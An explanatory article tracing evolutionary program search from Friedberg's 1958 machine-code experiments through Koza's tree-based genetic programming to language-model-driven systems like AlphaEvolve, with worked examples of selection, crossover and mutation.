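# From genetic programming to language models that evolve code

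## The parts of an evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search over programs is a way for a computer to write software, or small pieces of it, by trial and selection. The user supplies a test that scores any candidate program. The computer keeps a stock of candidates, scores them, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats until something scores well enough or the budget runs out. It is one branch of program synthesis, the automatic production of programs from examples, tests or a description. Its established name is genetic programming (GP), and classical GP alters programs at random. The first experiments, on machine code, date from 1958. Since 2022 several groups have used large language models to make the alterations, in systems such as FunSearch and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

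### The loop

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) sets out the procedure in seven lines. The computer first generates a population of random programs and runs each one. A piece of code called the evaluator compares what each program did with what the user wanted and returns a number, the program's fitness. In the selection step, the computer picks one or two programs as parents, favouring fitter ones. A variation operator then makes a new program from the parents. Mutation alters a randomly chosen part of one parent, and crossover combines randomly chosen parts of two. The new programs replace the old ones and the cycle repeats. At the end, the computer returns the best program it has found.

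The fitness score is often the only information the search gets about the goal, so a poorly designed evaluator will lead it to programs that score well but don't do what was intended. Evaluation also takes most of the time. Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 and say that runs typically last ten to fifty generations, so a run can involve thousands of programs, each of which may have to be run on many test cases.

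### A formula worked by hand

The same book follows a run small enough to check on paper. The task is to find a formula whose values match x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1. The search gets the target's values at 21 points, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and can build candidates from x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. Fitness here is the total error, found by adding up the gaps between candidate and target at all 21 points, ignoring sign. Lower is better and zero is perfect.

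The population has only four members, all randomly generated: x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2 and x. The target differs from x + 1 by x², for example, so the error of x + 1 is the sum of x² over the 21 points, which is 7.7.

| Candidate | Gap to target | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | Error over all 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | x² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 7.7 |
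| x² + 1 | x | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | x² + x − 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 17.98 |
| x | x² + 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 28.7 |

This run uses fitness-proportionate selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent grows with its fitness. The program x + 1 has the best chance, but the parent selected for mutation is the constant 2, which the computer stores as 2 + 0. Mutation deletes the 2 and grows a random bit of formula in its place, here x ÷ x. The child is x ÷ x + 0, which equals 1, even at x = 0, because the system defines anything divided by zero as 1. The child's error is 11.0, down from its parent's 17.98.

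The parents for the crossover are the two best programs, x·x + 1 and x + 1. The computer replaces the first x in x·x with a copy of the entire second parent, which produces the child (x + 1)·x + 1. This expands to x² + x + 1, which has an error of zero, so the run ends.

Real runs are much less lucky than this, as the book warns. The first parent has five places to cut and the second has three pieces that could be inserted, which makes 15 possible children. Even in this toy example, where the parents already contained every piece of the answer, only three of those children are the target. Eight have exactly the same error as one of the parents, so the crossover gained nothing, and the other four are worse than both.

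### Text and behaviour

*Semantic-based Distance Approaches in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2020) defines a program's behaviour, or "semantics", as the vector of outputs it gives on the test inputs. For the formulas above, that is a list of 21 numbers. Any number of programs with different texts can share the same behaviour, as x + 1, 1 + x and x + 1 − 0 do. Even programs that behave differently can get the same score. The formula x² + 1 and the constant 1 both have an error of 11.0, but their outputs match only at x = 0.

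Classical variation operators change a program's text, while selection acts on its score. *Local Search, Semantics, and Genetic Programming* (2023) criticizes these operators as blind because knowing the parents' outputs does not help predict the child's. A small edit can have a huge effect. For example, changing the multiplication sign to a minus in the perfect formula (x + 1)·x + 1 reduces it to the constant 2.

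A mutation can also have no effect. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) measured how often this happens in ordinary software. The researchers took 22 programs, from sorting routines to the search tool grep, and made hundreds of copies of each. In each copy they made one random edit, which duplicated a statement, deleted one, or swapped two. They edited only code that the tests run, and they counted edits that compiled to the same optimised code once. Of these variants, 36.8% still passed every test. The rest failed to compile or failed at least one test.

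Weak tests don't seem to be the main reason programs survived edits, since four sorting programs with complete test coverage still survived about 27% of them. The researchers also inspected 35 harmless variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different whitespace, and ten changed internal variables in ways that never affected the output. Every program started out passing all its tests, so no edit could count as an improvement. The experiment therefore measures only how edits divide between damage and no visible change, and neither outcome gives a search algorithm much guidance.

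The search is also harder because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Poli and colleagues report that in many simple languages, such as formulas without loops, the share of programs that compute any given function settles at a constant past a certain length, so solutions don't become more common among even longer programs. In languages with loops, many random programs never finish, so an evaluator needs a time limit. For one simple machine language, Poli and Langdon estimated that the chance of a random program halting shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is its length.

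### Choosing parents

The most common selection rule in GP is the tournament. The computer draws a few programs at random, and the best of them becomes a parent. With the four formulas above and tournaments of two (drawing with replacement), x + 1 wins if it is drawn at least once, which has a 7 in 16 chance. The others have chances of 5, 3 and 1 in 16. A program's chance depends only on its rank, so if the error of x + 1 dropped from 7.7 to 0.001, its chance would still be 7 in 16. This prevents a single very good program from taking over the next generation at once.

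Poli and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the whole population descends from one individual after roughly log_T(population size) generations, where T is the tournament size. That is only about ten generations for 1,024 programs with tournaments of two, and about six for a million programs with tournaments of ten.

The (1+1) scheme, at the opposite extreme from a population of a million, has one parent and one child. The computer mutates the parent, scores the child, and replaces the parent with the child if the child scores at least as well. Because a child with an equal score replaces its parent, the search can drift through edits that change the program's text but not its score, and may reach a program that is one edit away from a better one.

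When scores are noisy, this scheme can either re-test the parent each time or keep its first score. Earlier theoretical work assumed that the parent should be re-tested, and found that very little noise was then enough to ruin the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) showed that a search over strings of bits tolerates much more noise if it keeps the parent's first score until a child replaces it.

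The worked example shows the weakness of the (1+1) scheme, which keeps only one program at a time. A search at x + 1 (error 7.7) would discard x² + 1 (error 11.0), and with it the squared term that the crossover needed. The search could still reach the target through one lucky mutation, such as replacing the 1 with x·x + 1.

### Islands

A larger population gives the search more to fall back on only while its members differ. Once selection has filled the population with near copies of one program, the search has converged, and if better programs remain to be found, it has converged too early. The underlying difficulty, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), is that on many problems the way to the best solution leads through solutions that score badly, and a search that always follows the score never visits them.

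One remedy is the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and the computer occasionally copies some of the best programs from one to another. This adds two settings, which Whitley, Rana and Heckendorn (1998), in *The Island Model Genetic Algorithm*, call the migration interval (the number of generations between exchanges) and the migration size (the number of individuals that move). In their setup, the islands form a ring, and copies of the top 5% of one island replace the worst 5% of another.

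They also give a simple argument for when splitting a population into islands helps. Suppose each island has probability X of solving a problem with its share of the computing budget, and one big population has probability Y with the whole budget. With M islands, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − X)^M. If Y = 0.1, ten islands do much better than the big population when X = 0.05, with a chance of about 0.40, but slightly worse when X = 0.01, with a chance of about 0.096. So islands help if a small population is not much worse than a large one, which depends on the problem.

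The outcome of a search can be sensitive to the migration interval. Whitley and colleagues modelled four islands on a deceptive problem over strings of four bits, where 1111 is the best answer and 0000 a decoy. A single population ended at the decoy. With migration every generation, all four islands reached 1111. With migration every second generation, only one did, and the islands settled on different answers. With migration every third generation, all four went to 0000. The model leaves out mutation, so the exact numbers mean little for real searches, but it does show that migration both mixes the islands and adds selection pressure, because only the best strings migrate.

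### The MAP-Elites archive

Mouret and Clune's own remedy, an algorithm called MAP-Elites, reserves places for programs that are different. The user picks a few traits and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of traits. Their example is robots sorted by height and weight, with the fastest robot in each cell. The search starts by placing some random solutions in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a variant of the solution there, and measures the variant's traits and score. It stores the variant if the cell for those traits is empty or holds a worse solution.

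The four formulas from before make a tiny grid if we sort them by length and by how often x occurs in them:

| | x occurs at most once | x occurs twice or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 symbols | x + 1 (error 7.7) | empty |
| 4 symbols or more | empty | x·x + 1 (error 11.0) |

The constant 2 and plain x belong in the same cell as x + 1 and lose to it. Suppose mutation then produces x·x, with an error of 21.0. This is worse than anything in the grid, but x·x stays because its cell is empty. It is then as likely as any other occupant to be the next parent. The formula x + 2 has a much lower error of 13.3, but it is discarded because it loses to x + 1, which already holds that cell. If mutation produces (x + 1)·x + 1, it replaces x·x + 1.

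Some cells may never be filled, because no program has that combination of traits or because the search never finds one. Mouret and Clune also report that MAP-Elites tends to find a better single solution than ordinary search, but they published this in a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments.

Many newer systems use islands and grids together. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the AlphaEvolve paper mentions both ideas as inspirations and gives few details, while the open-source OpenEvolve gives every island its own grid. *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves search-engine ranking code, does the same. Its grid sorts programs by code length and by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) from the rest of the population. Because both traits are properties of the text, two programs that behave identically can sit in different cells and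 count as diverse.

### Language models, prompts and temperature

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a model learns to make this prediction during pretraining, from a vast amount of text. To generate text, the computer draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A prompt is the text the user supplies at the start, which can be an instruction, some examples, or a program to improve. It changes the output without changing the model.

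Temperature controls how random the draw is. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the textbook's example, the text "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" at probability 0.44 and "that" at 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5 these become roughly 0.58 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.35 and 0.15. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note that low temperatures give repetitive text and high ones give incoherent text.

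In an evolutionary search, a language model trained on human-written code can replace random edits as the variation operator. The system puts one or more good programs into a prompt and samples a new program from the model. The rest of the loop can stay the same. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve this way, with the model mutating programs and the user's evaluator serving as the fitness function.

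## From machine code to program trees, 1958 to the 1990s

Random changes to ordinary source code usually break it. For example, the Python expression `x*y-(x+2)` has nine characters, and only two of the nine possible single-character deletions leave code that runs. Deleting the y gives `x*-(x+2)`, and deleting the second x gives `x*y-(+2)`. The other seven versions stop with an error and get the same failing score, so selection has no basis for preferring one of them over another.

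Much early work on GP went into getting around this problem. Each system stores its programs in a form that still runs after a random change, and restricts what the programs can be to make this possible.

The idea of evolving programs predates the first experiments. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared changes in a machine's structure to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In Turing's proposal, a person judged the results, with no automatic score.

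### Friedberg's 64 instructions

Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, published "A Learning Machine" in January 1958. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he had done the work the summer before on an IBM 704 computer. He used the 704 to simulate a much simpler computer of his own design, called Herman, together with a "Teacher" that checked Herman's answers and a "Learner" that altered Herman's program.

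A program for Herman was a list of exactly 64 instructions. Friedberg designed the machine so that every 14-bit number was a legal instruction, which meant Herman could run any 64 of them as a program. This ruled out invalid programs, but it also made the machine so primitive that even small tasks took several instructions.

The Learner worked on one program at a time. For each of the 64 places in the list, it kept two instructions, one in use and one in reserve. When the program got an answer right, each instruction in use gained credit. After failures, the Learner could swap the two instructions for a place, depending on their credit, and occasionally it replaced one of them with a new random instruction. In effect, it ran 64 searches in parallel, one for each place.

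One of the tasks was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and leave the answer in a set place in memory. Herman managed tasks like this, but it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest. Friedberg told the Crimson that he wasn't satisfied with how these successes came about. He said he was about as close to his final goal as the first person to see paper stick to a comb was to inventing radio.

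The AND task helps explain what went wrong. The right answer is 0 for three of the four possible inputs, so a program that always answers 0 is right 75% of the time on random inputs. All its instructions receive credit for this, including the ones that do nothing, and that credit does not help find a program that uses both bits.

### The 1959 follow-up

In follow-up experiments reported in 1959, the computer wrote random programs into a reserved part of its own memory instead of using a simulated machine. The programs used only four kinds of instruction: load a word, store it, complement it, and jump to another place if it is positive. They could fail in ways that Friedberg's design ruled out, so the experimenter had to add restrictions. The experimenter kept data and instructions in separate parts of memory, because otherwise the machine would eventually try to execute data and halt. A checking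 routine also intercepted every jump and ended the trial if the program had already run too long.

The main task was to copy a word from one place in memory to another, usually with programs of 16 instructions. The experimenter compared three ways of changing a program after a failure:

| Change after each failure | Typical number of trials before success |
|---|---|
| Write a completely new random program | about 2,500 |
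| Rewrite one instruction, taking each in turn | about 6,000 |
| Rewrite one instruction, chosen by credit scores much like Friedberg's | over 100,000 |

The fastest method was to write a new random program each time, which involves no learning. The search that used credit scores was about 40 times slower. The task was very easy, which favors random search, but this is still a bad result for credit scores.

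Random search alone would not get far either. Suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of solving a task. If it must also solve a second, equally hard task to count as a success, the chance falls to about one in 90 billion. The follow-up estimated that such a double task might take a million hours of computer time. It also suggested building each new program from lines of two successful ones, as a child gets genes from two parents. The numbers of trials for the separate tasks might then add up instead of multiplying. This is crossover, proposed for programs in 1959, but the experimenter had not yet tried it.

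Around the same time, Kilburn, Grimsdale and Sumner (1959) ran machine learning experiments at the University of Manchester on one of the first computers to store its program in memory.

### Minsky's objection

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, cited Friedberg's work as an important example of failure. Herman took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

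Minsky had two explanations. The first was that a search that improves a program by small steps needs some of those steps to make the program slightly better. In hard problems, he argued, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the search has nothing to guide it. He called this the mesa phenomenon. The experiment on ordinary software described in the previous section fits this explanation well, since random edits there either broke something or had no visible effect.

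The other explanation is that credit for a program's success is hard to divide among its instructions. If a chess program wins after a million internal decisions, giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are more or less independent. Instructions depend on each other. An instruction that stores a number in place 7 is useful only if a later one reads place 7, and when that later instruction changes, the credit the first one has earned no longer shows whether it is useful. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines.

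In a second paper, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North reported a series of improvements and compared machines that graded their instructions with machines that did not. The machines that used grading did better, and Friedberg and his colleagues took this as evidence that grading can help. Minsky disagreed. Even with the improvements and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the system was still a little worse than chance. He thought the changes had helped only by making the search take larger and more random steps, which brought it closer to plain guessing. He wanted to see the machine beat chance before he accepted that it was learning.

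That seems right to me as a standard, and the 1959 follow-up supports it.

The clearest success in the second paper came when Friedberg and his co-authors split problems into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this method did not grade individual instructions. GP later dropped such grading too and scores only whole programs. A useful piece of code spreads because the programs that contain it become parents more often.

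### Fogel's state machines

In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel gave up computer instructions and evolved finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states. When it reads a symbol, it produces an output symbol and moves to a new state, and a table says which. The small machine below predicts the next symbol in the repeating sequence 001001001, starting in state A:

| Current state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
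|---|---|---|
| A | predicts 0, moves to B | predicts 0, stays in A |
| B | predicts 1, moves to A | predicts 0, moves to A |

It needs two states to track whether the 0 it has just read was the first or the second of the pair.

McDermott and O'Reilly list five mutations in a typical system of this kind: add a state, delete one, change the starting state, change an output symbol, or change where a transition leads. The machine runs as long as every box in its table is filled. Only deletion requires a repair, because transitions that led to the deleted state need a new destination. Scores also change more gradually than Herman's did. If a mutation changes the 1 in the table of the machine above to a 0, the machine predicts 0 every time and is still right two times out of three.

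In one experiment Fogel, with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, evolved machines to predict whether the next whole number would be prime. The evaluator rewarded correct predictions, and the search settled on a single-state machine that always answered "not prime". Only 168 of the first thousand numbers are prime, so that answer is right about 83% of the time, and its accuracy improves as primes become rarer.

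McDermott and O'Reilly say that Fogel's work can probably be called the first successful GP. They also credit Fogel with the first explicit crossover for programs, in 1967, although the 1959 follow-up to Friedberg had already suggested the idea. The weakness of a finite-state machine is that its only memory is its current state, so no such machine can, for example, multiply numbers of arbitrary length.

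### Cramer's and Koza's trees

Representing a program as a tree lets a computer change it in larger pieces without breaking its syntax. Each operation is a node, and its inputs are the branches below it. The formula x × y − (x + 2) has a minus sign at the top, with x × y on one branch and x + 2 on the other. Each branch is a complete expression, so the computer can replace it with another and the brackets will still match.

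According to McDermott and O'Reilly, Nichael Cramer was the first to evolve programs in this form, in 1985. Cramer used a small, purpose-built language and evolved a function that multiplies two numbers. In a language with loops and an instruction that adds 1, multiplication takes only two nested loops: repeat x times, repeat y times, add 1 to z. McDermott and O'Reilly call the work a simple proof of concept. Other researchers in the 1980s evolved lists of rules that played poker or navigated mazes, and Lisp programs for the prisoner's dilemma.

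John Koza turned program trees into a general method and is usually credited with founding the modern field. *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997) starts from John Holland's genetic algorithms, which typically apply selection, crossover and mutation to fixed-length strings. Koza applied the same operations to programs written in Lisp, where a program's text already has the shape of a tree. The formula above is (− (× x y) (+ x 2)) in Lisp, with each operation written before its branches.

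Suppose the other parent is (× 3 y). Crossover picks a random branch in each parent, say (× x y) in the first and y in the second, and swaps them. The children are (− y (+ x 2)) and (× 3 (× x y)), which are y − (x + 2) and 3xy in ordinary notation. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, for instance (+ x 2) with (sin x).

A program with matching brackets can still fail when it runs. Koza therefore required **closure**, which means that every function has to accept any value that another function, a variable or a constant might produce. This is why the worked example in the previous section defined x ÷ 0 as 1. Similarly, a square root function has to return a number for negative inputs, for example by ignoring the sign. Comparisons such as x > 2 are also a problem, because they return true or false instead of a number that the next function can add to. One solution is a function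 with four branches that compares the values of the first two and returns the value of the third or fourth, depending on the result. It takes numbers and returns a number, so it can go anywhere in the tree.

The best-known early example is an artificial ant that has a limited number of moves and turns to follow the Santa Fe trail, a broken trail of 89 pieces of food on a grid. The leaves of the program tree are the actions move forward, turn left and turn right. The functions test whether there is food straight ahead or carry out several actions in order. Any combination of these is a program that can run, so closure is satisfied automatically. The score is the amount of food eaten, so partial solutions get partial credit. A program that moves if there is food ahead and otherwise turns left will follow the trail around corners until it reaches the first gap, and then spin in place. To go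 further, a program needs a way to cross gaps. Koza's search found programs that ate all 89 pieces.

By the time Koza's first book on GP came out in 1992, his team had applied the method to 81 problems from several branches of artificial intelligence. McDermott and O'Reilly note that Koza kept mutation to a minimum to show that GP was different from random search, a comparison that Friedberg's machine had failed. Researchers dispute how much of GP's success was due to crossover.

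### Types and repairs

Closure requires every function to accept any value, so the search wastes time on programs that run but make no sense, such as one that adds a temperature to a true-or-false answer. Strongly typed GP declares a type for each function's inputs and output. The computer then builds and edits trees only in ways that respect the types, so a branch that returns true or false can replace only another such branch. This makes the search space smaller, but crossover has fewer places to cut, and if the designer declares the types too narrowly, a good program may be impossible to build.

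*Genetic Programming for Pedestrians* (Banzhaf, 1993) took the opposite approach and let people evolve programs with an ordinary genetic algorithm. The algorithm works on simple strings, and extra steps translate each string into a program, edit it and repair it. Banzhaf tested this on predicting integer sequences. With a repair step, the variation operators can be as crude as the designer likes, but the program that the computer scores may differ quite a lot from the one the string encoded.

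### From integers to a program

Grammatical evolution also keeps a simple list, this time of integers, but uses a grammar to turn it into a program. A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols until only program text is left. McDermott and O'Reilly give a small one, which can be written like this:

- E (an expression) becomes O E E (option 0) or V (option 1).
- O (an operator) becomes + (option 0) or × (option 1).
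- V (a variable) becomes x (option 0) or y (option 1).

The computer starts with E and always replaces the leftmost symbol that still has a rule. To choose an option, it takes the next integer, divides it by the number of options and uses the remainder. With the list 4, 1, 17, 61, 11, 8, this goes as follows:

| Integer | Remainder | Replacement | Program so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | start | E |
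| 4 | 0 | E becomes O E E | O E E |
| 1 | 1 | O becomes × | × E E |
| 17 | 1 | E becomes V | × V E |
| 61 | 1 | V becomes y | × y E |
| 11 | 1 | E becomes V | × y V |
| 8 | 0 | V becomes x | × y x |

The result is y × x. Any further integers in the list go unused.

Mutation can now change any integer to any other. Changing the 4 to a 6 has no effect, since both leave a remainder of 0. But changing the 17 to an 18 affects how all the integers after it are read. The E becomes O E E, so the 61, which used to choose the variable y, now chooses an operator. The integers run out with the program unfinished at × × x E E. Many systems then go back to the start of the list and keep reading, but here every pass through the six integers leaves one more unfinished E than the pass before. The program is never finished, so the system has to treat it as a failure.

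Any program that grammatical evolution finishes is grammatical, but a small edit near the start of the list can produce a completely different program, and some lists produce none. McDermott and O'Reilly report that critics have objected to this disruption. An older kind of grammatical GP avoids the disruption by storing the tree of replacements and swapping only branches that grew from the same symbol.

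The main attraction of a grammar is that the designer can write knowledge into it. If good programs are likely to have a condition inside a loop, the grammar can allow only programs of that shape.

### Lists, graphs and stacks

Linear GP returned to something close to Friedberg's format, a list of simple instructions carried out in order. The instructions read and write a few storage places called registers, and one register holds the answer at the end. An example from McDermott and O'Reilly has three instructions:

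1. r0 = x0 + x1
2. r1 = r0 × 2
3. r0 = r1 × r1

The answer is the final value of r0, 4(x0 + x1)². Without the second instruction, the program still runs but returns the square of r1's initial value. Mutation can replace any instruction, and crossover can exchange stretches of two lists. Linear GP differs from Friedberg's system in its search, which uses a population and scores whole programs. Peter Nordin evolved lists of machine instructions, which run much faster because the processor executes them directly. The textbook *Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues, 1998) covers this work in detail. In its foreword, Koza counts more than 800 papers on GP since 1992, by some 200 authors.

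Cartesian GP stores a graph as a list of integers. Each group of three integers describes a node, with two numbers for where its inputs come from and one for its function. Suppose the inputs x, y and z are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the nodes are numbered from 3 upwards, and the functions 0 to 3 are +, −, × and ÷. The list 012 210 102 231 040 353 then describes six nodes. Node 4 (from 210) is z + y, and node 7 (from 040) is x plus node 4, or x + z + y. If node 7 is the output, only nodes 4 and 7 are used, and mutations to the 12 integers of the other four nodes don't change the result. A search that accepts equal scores can drift through such mutations, as described for the (1+1) scheme. Each node may take its inputs only from lower numbers, which rules out circular definitions. Unlike a tree, a graph can use the same result several times without repeating the code for it.

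In stack-based GP, the computer skips any instruction that lacks enough inputs, which is perhaps the simplest rule of all. A stack is a pile of values from which the program takes the top ones first. A variable or constant puts its value on the pile, while a function takes its inputs off and puts its result back. The formula from the start of this section becomes x y × x 2 + −. Without the y, the multiplication has only one value to work with, so the computer skips it. The rest gives x − (x + 2), which is −2. All seven possible deletions leave a program that runs, compared with two out of nine for the Python text.

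Push, a language made for GP, extends this to several types of data by giving each type its own stack. A function that needs a whole number and a true-or-false value takes each from its own stack, so the types can't clash. Push also keeps the program's own code on stacks that the program can read and change. Evolved Push programs can therefore build loops and reusable parts, and copy themselves, without the designer providing a special form for each.

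All of these schemes require the designer to make some decisions before the search starts, and more searching cannot make up for a missing function or a limit that is too tight.

| Scheme | What the designer fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| Friedberg's list | the number of instructions, and a machine on which every bit pattern is legal |
| Finite-state machine | the input and output symbols |
| Koza's trees | functions that accept any value, the variables and constants, and usually a limit on size |
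| Typed trees | the same functions and limits, plus a type for every input and output |
| Grammatical evolution | the grammar, and what to do when the integers run out |
| Linear GP | the instructions, the number of registers and which one holds the answer |
| Cartesian GP | the number of nodes, the functions and how many inputs each takes |
| Push | the instructions, the types of data and a limit on running time |

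## What random crossover and mutation do to a program

The representations in the previous section ensure that a program still runs after a random change, but not that it improves. Most random edits harm the program or have no effect. Since the early 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether crossover achieves anything that mutation can't.

### Three operators on one pair of trees

The target is again x² + x + 1, and the error is again the total over 21 points. Parent A is x·x + 0·x, a tree with seven nodes. The term 0·x is always zero, so the tree computes x² and has an error of 21.0. Parent B is 1 − x, with three nodes and an error of 22.0.

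Subtree crossover and subtree mutation replace whole branches, as in Koza's system. Most systems keep only one child from each crossover, here a copy of parent A with one of its branches replaced by a branch from parent B. Point mutation keeps the tree's shape and swaps a node for another that takes the same number of inputs, so × can become ÷ and 0 can become x. It usually changes each node with some small probability, so one child can have several changes.

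| Operator | Edit to parent A | Child | Error (parent: 21.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtree crossover | 1 replaces 0·x | x·x + 1 | 11.0 |
| Subtree crossover | 1 − x replaces the first x | (1 − x)·x + 0·x | 36.4 |
| Subtree crossover | 1 − x replaces the last x | x·x + 0·(1 − x) | 21.0 |
| Subtree mutation | x + 0.5 replaces 0·x | x·x + (x + 0.5) | 10.5 |
| Subtree mutation | x − 3 replaces x·x | (x − 3) + 0·x | 91.7 |
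| Subtree mutation | x − 3 replaces the last x | x·x + 0·(x − 3) | 21.0 |
| Point mutation | the first × becomes ÷ | x ÷ x + 0·x | 11.0 |
| Point mutation | + becomes × | (x·x)·(0·x) | 28.7 |
| Point mutation | + becomes − | x·x − 0·x | 21.0 |

The last x in parent A sits under a multiplication by zero, so no edit there can change the output. GP researchers call such code an intron, a term borrowed from genetics. The edit that turned x·x into x ÷ x is a trap because it nearly halved the error but removed the x² that the target needs.

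Crossover can cut parent A at any of seven places and insert any of three branches from parent B, which makes 21 possible children. Four of them have a lower error than parent A, ten have a higher error and seven have the same error. Five of those seven produce exactly the same outputs as parent A. The other two compute x² + x, which is wrong by 1 at every point, so their error is also 21.0.

This count treats all nodes as equally likely to be picked. Since most nodes in a typical tree are leaves, picking this way often just swaps one leaf for another, so Koza suggested picking a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time. For these two parents, Koza's rule raises the share of worse children from 48% to 91%, because crossover now nearly always inserts all of parent B. Trees this small exaggerate the effect, but the example illustrates that bigger exchanges are riskier.

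### How often edits help

Poli and colleagues report that crossover traditionally produces about 90% of the children in a GP run and mutation about 1%. The effect of crossover therefore matters most. Nordin and Banzhaf began measuring it in 1995. In runs that evolved lists of machine instructions, the children were less than half as fit as their parents in about 75% of crossovers. Most of the others were neutral, meaning within 2.5% of the parents' fitness, and few were better. Measurements on trees gave similar figures. Teller evolved programs as graphs and found that fewer than 10% of crossovers improved on the parents.

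The exact percentages depend on whether the researcher compares a child with its better parent, its worse parent or the average of the two. They are also averages over whole runs, and the share of helpful crossovers probably falls during a run, because a bad random program is easier to improve than a good one.

A single point mutation can make a working program much worse. In Langdon's study of the artificial ant problem, the shortest programs that eat all 89 pieces of food have 11 nodes. No program one point mutation away from these eats more than 36 pieces, and most eat fewer than 24. A search that improves programs in small steps therefore gets almost no sign that it is close to a solution. Among longer programs, Langdon found large plateaus, where many neighbouring programs have exactly the same score.

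Longer programs are also less sensitive to edits. For one idealised type of machine, Langdon calculated that the effect of a single point mutation on fitness shrinks as 1/length. Extra inactive code gives crossover more places to cut harmlessly, and one theory is that evolved programs grow for this reason.

### The building block hypothesis

The traditional reason for using crossover, even though three quarters of crossovers do serious damage, comes from John Holland's work on genetic algorithms. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes the building block hypothesis, in which crossover combines short pieces that confer high fitness into larger pieces, and eventually into a full solution.

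Holland's schema theorem, from 1975, is the usual mathematical support for this. A schema is a pattern that many strings can share. For example, 1\*1\*\*\*\*\*\*\* matches any string of ten bits with a 1 in the first and third places. With fitness-proportionate selection and crossover at a single random point, and leaving out mutation, the theorem is:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H) / f̄) · (1 − p · d(H) / (L − 1))

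Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match the pattern H in generation t, and E is the expected value. f(H) is the average fitness of those strings, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The last bracket accounts for crossover breaking up the pattern, where p is the crossover rate, L is the length of the strings, and d(H) is the distance between the outermost fixed positions in the pattern.

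Suppose ten strings match the pattern above, they are 1.5 times as fit as average, and p is 0.9. The two fixed places are 2 apart, so crossover breaks at most 0.9 × 2/9 = 20% of the matching strings, and the theorem guarantees at least 10 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 12 of them on average in the next generation. If the fixed places were 8 apart, the guarantee would fall to 3. Short patterns with above-average fitness therefore spread.

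This describes survival over one generation. It does not imply that joining two good patterns gives a better one, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters for crossover.

Koza argued informally that the same reasoning applies to program trees, with branches in place of bit patterns. *The Troubling Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming* (O'Reilly and Oppacher, 1992) derived a schema theorem for trees and found several problems with the idea. A building block needs consistently good fitness, but the value of a piece of code depends heavily on the program around it. For example, x·x contributes to the result of x·x + 1 but has no effect on the result of 0·(x·x). Crossover keeps moving code into new surroundings. A building block also has to stay small relative to its program, but program sizes change more or less at random.

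Crossover is also more likely to break larger blocks. A tree with 20 nodes has 19 links between nodes. A block of three connected nodes contains two of those links, so a random cut breaks it 11% of the time. A block of 11 nodes contains ten links and breaks 53% of the time. As the search gets closer to a solution, the next crossover is therefore more likely to break the blocks it has assembled. Koza replied to this kind of objection that selection makes extra copies of good programs, which gives their blocks many chances to survive. That works only if the good block improves the program's score.

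Langdon looked for building blocks in short programs for the ant and found none. The patterns with the best average fitness contained no solutions, and some parts of real solutions had below-average fitness. Langdon suggested the problem might be too simple to have building blocks.

Parity problems are another bad case. The task is to say whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious building block is XOR, which does this for two bits, but a program made only of XORs gets exactly half the test cases right until it takes every input into account, when it gets all of them right. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems*, compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

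The best argument for crossover is that it clearly wins on some problems. Watson constructed one in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem*. A search that only mutates faces an exponential number of dead ends, while a search with crossover always has a path of steadily rising fitness to the solution. Watson designed the problem to be as easy as possible for crossover, so his result shows that crossover can work, but not how often real problems have this structure. By contrast, Fogel and Angeline, in *Assessing the Relevance of Processing Building Blocks*, tested several kinds of crossover on systems of linear equations and found that the kind that breaks up building blocks the most gave the best solutions.

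### The headless chicken test

Jones, in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, proposed a direct test of whether crossover helps. A population is meant to let its members pass useful parts to each other. The test replaces one of the two parents with a completely random individual, which Jones called headless chicken crossover, and runs the search again. If the results are just as good, the parents were not passing anything useful to each other, and crossover was only a large mutation, or macromutation.

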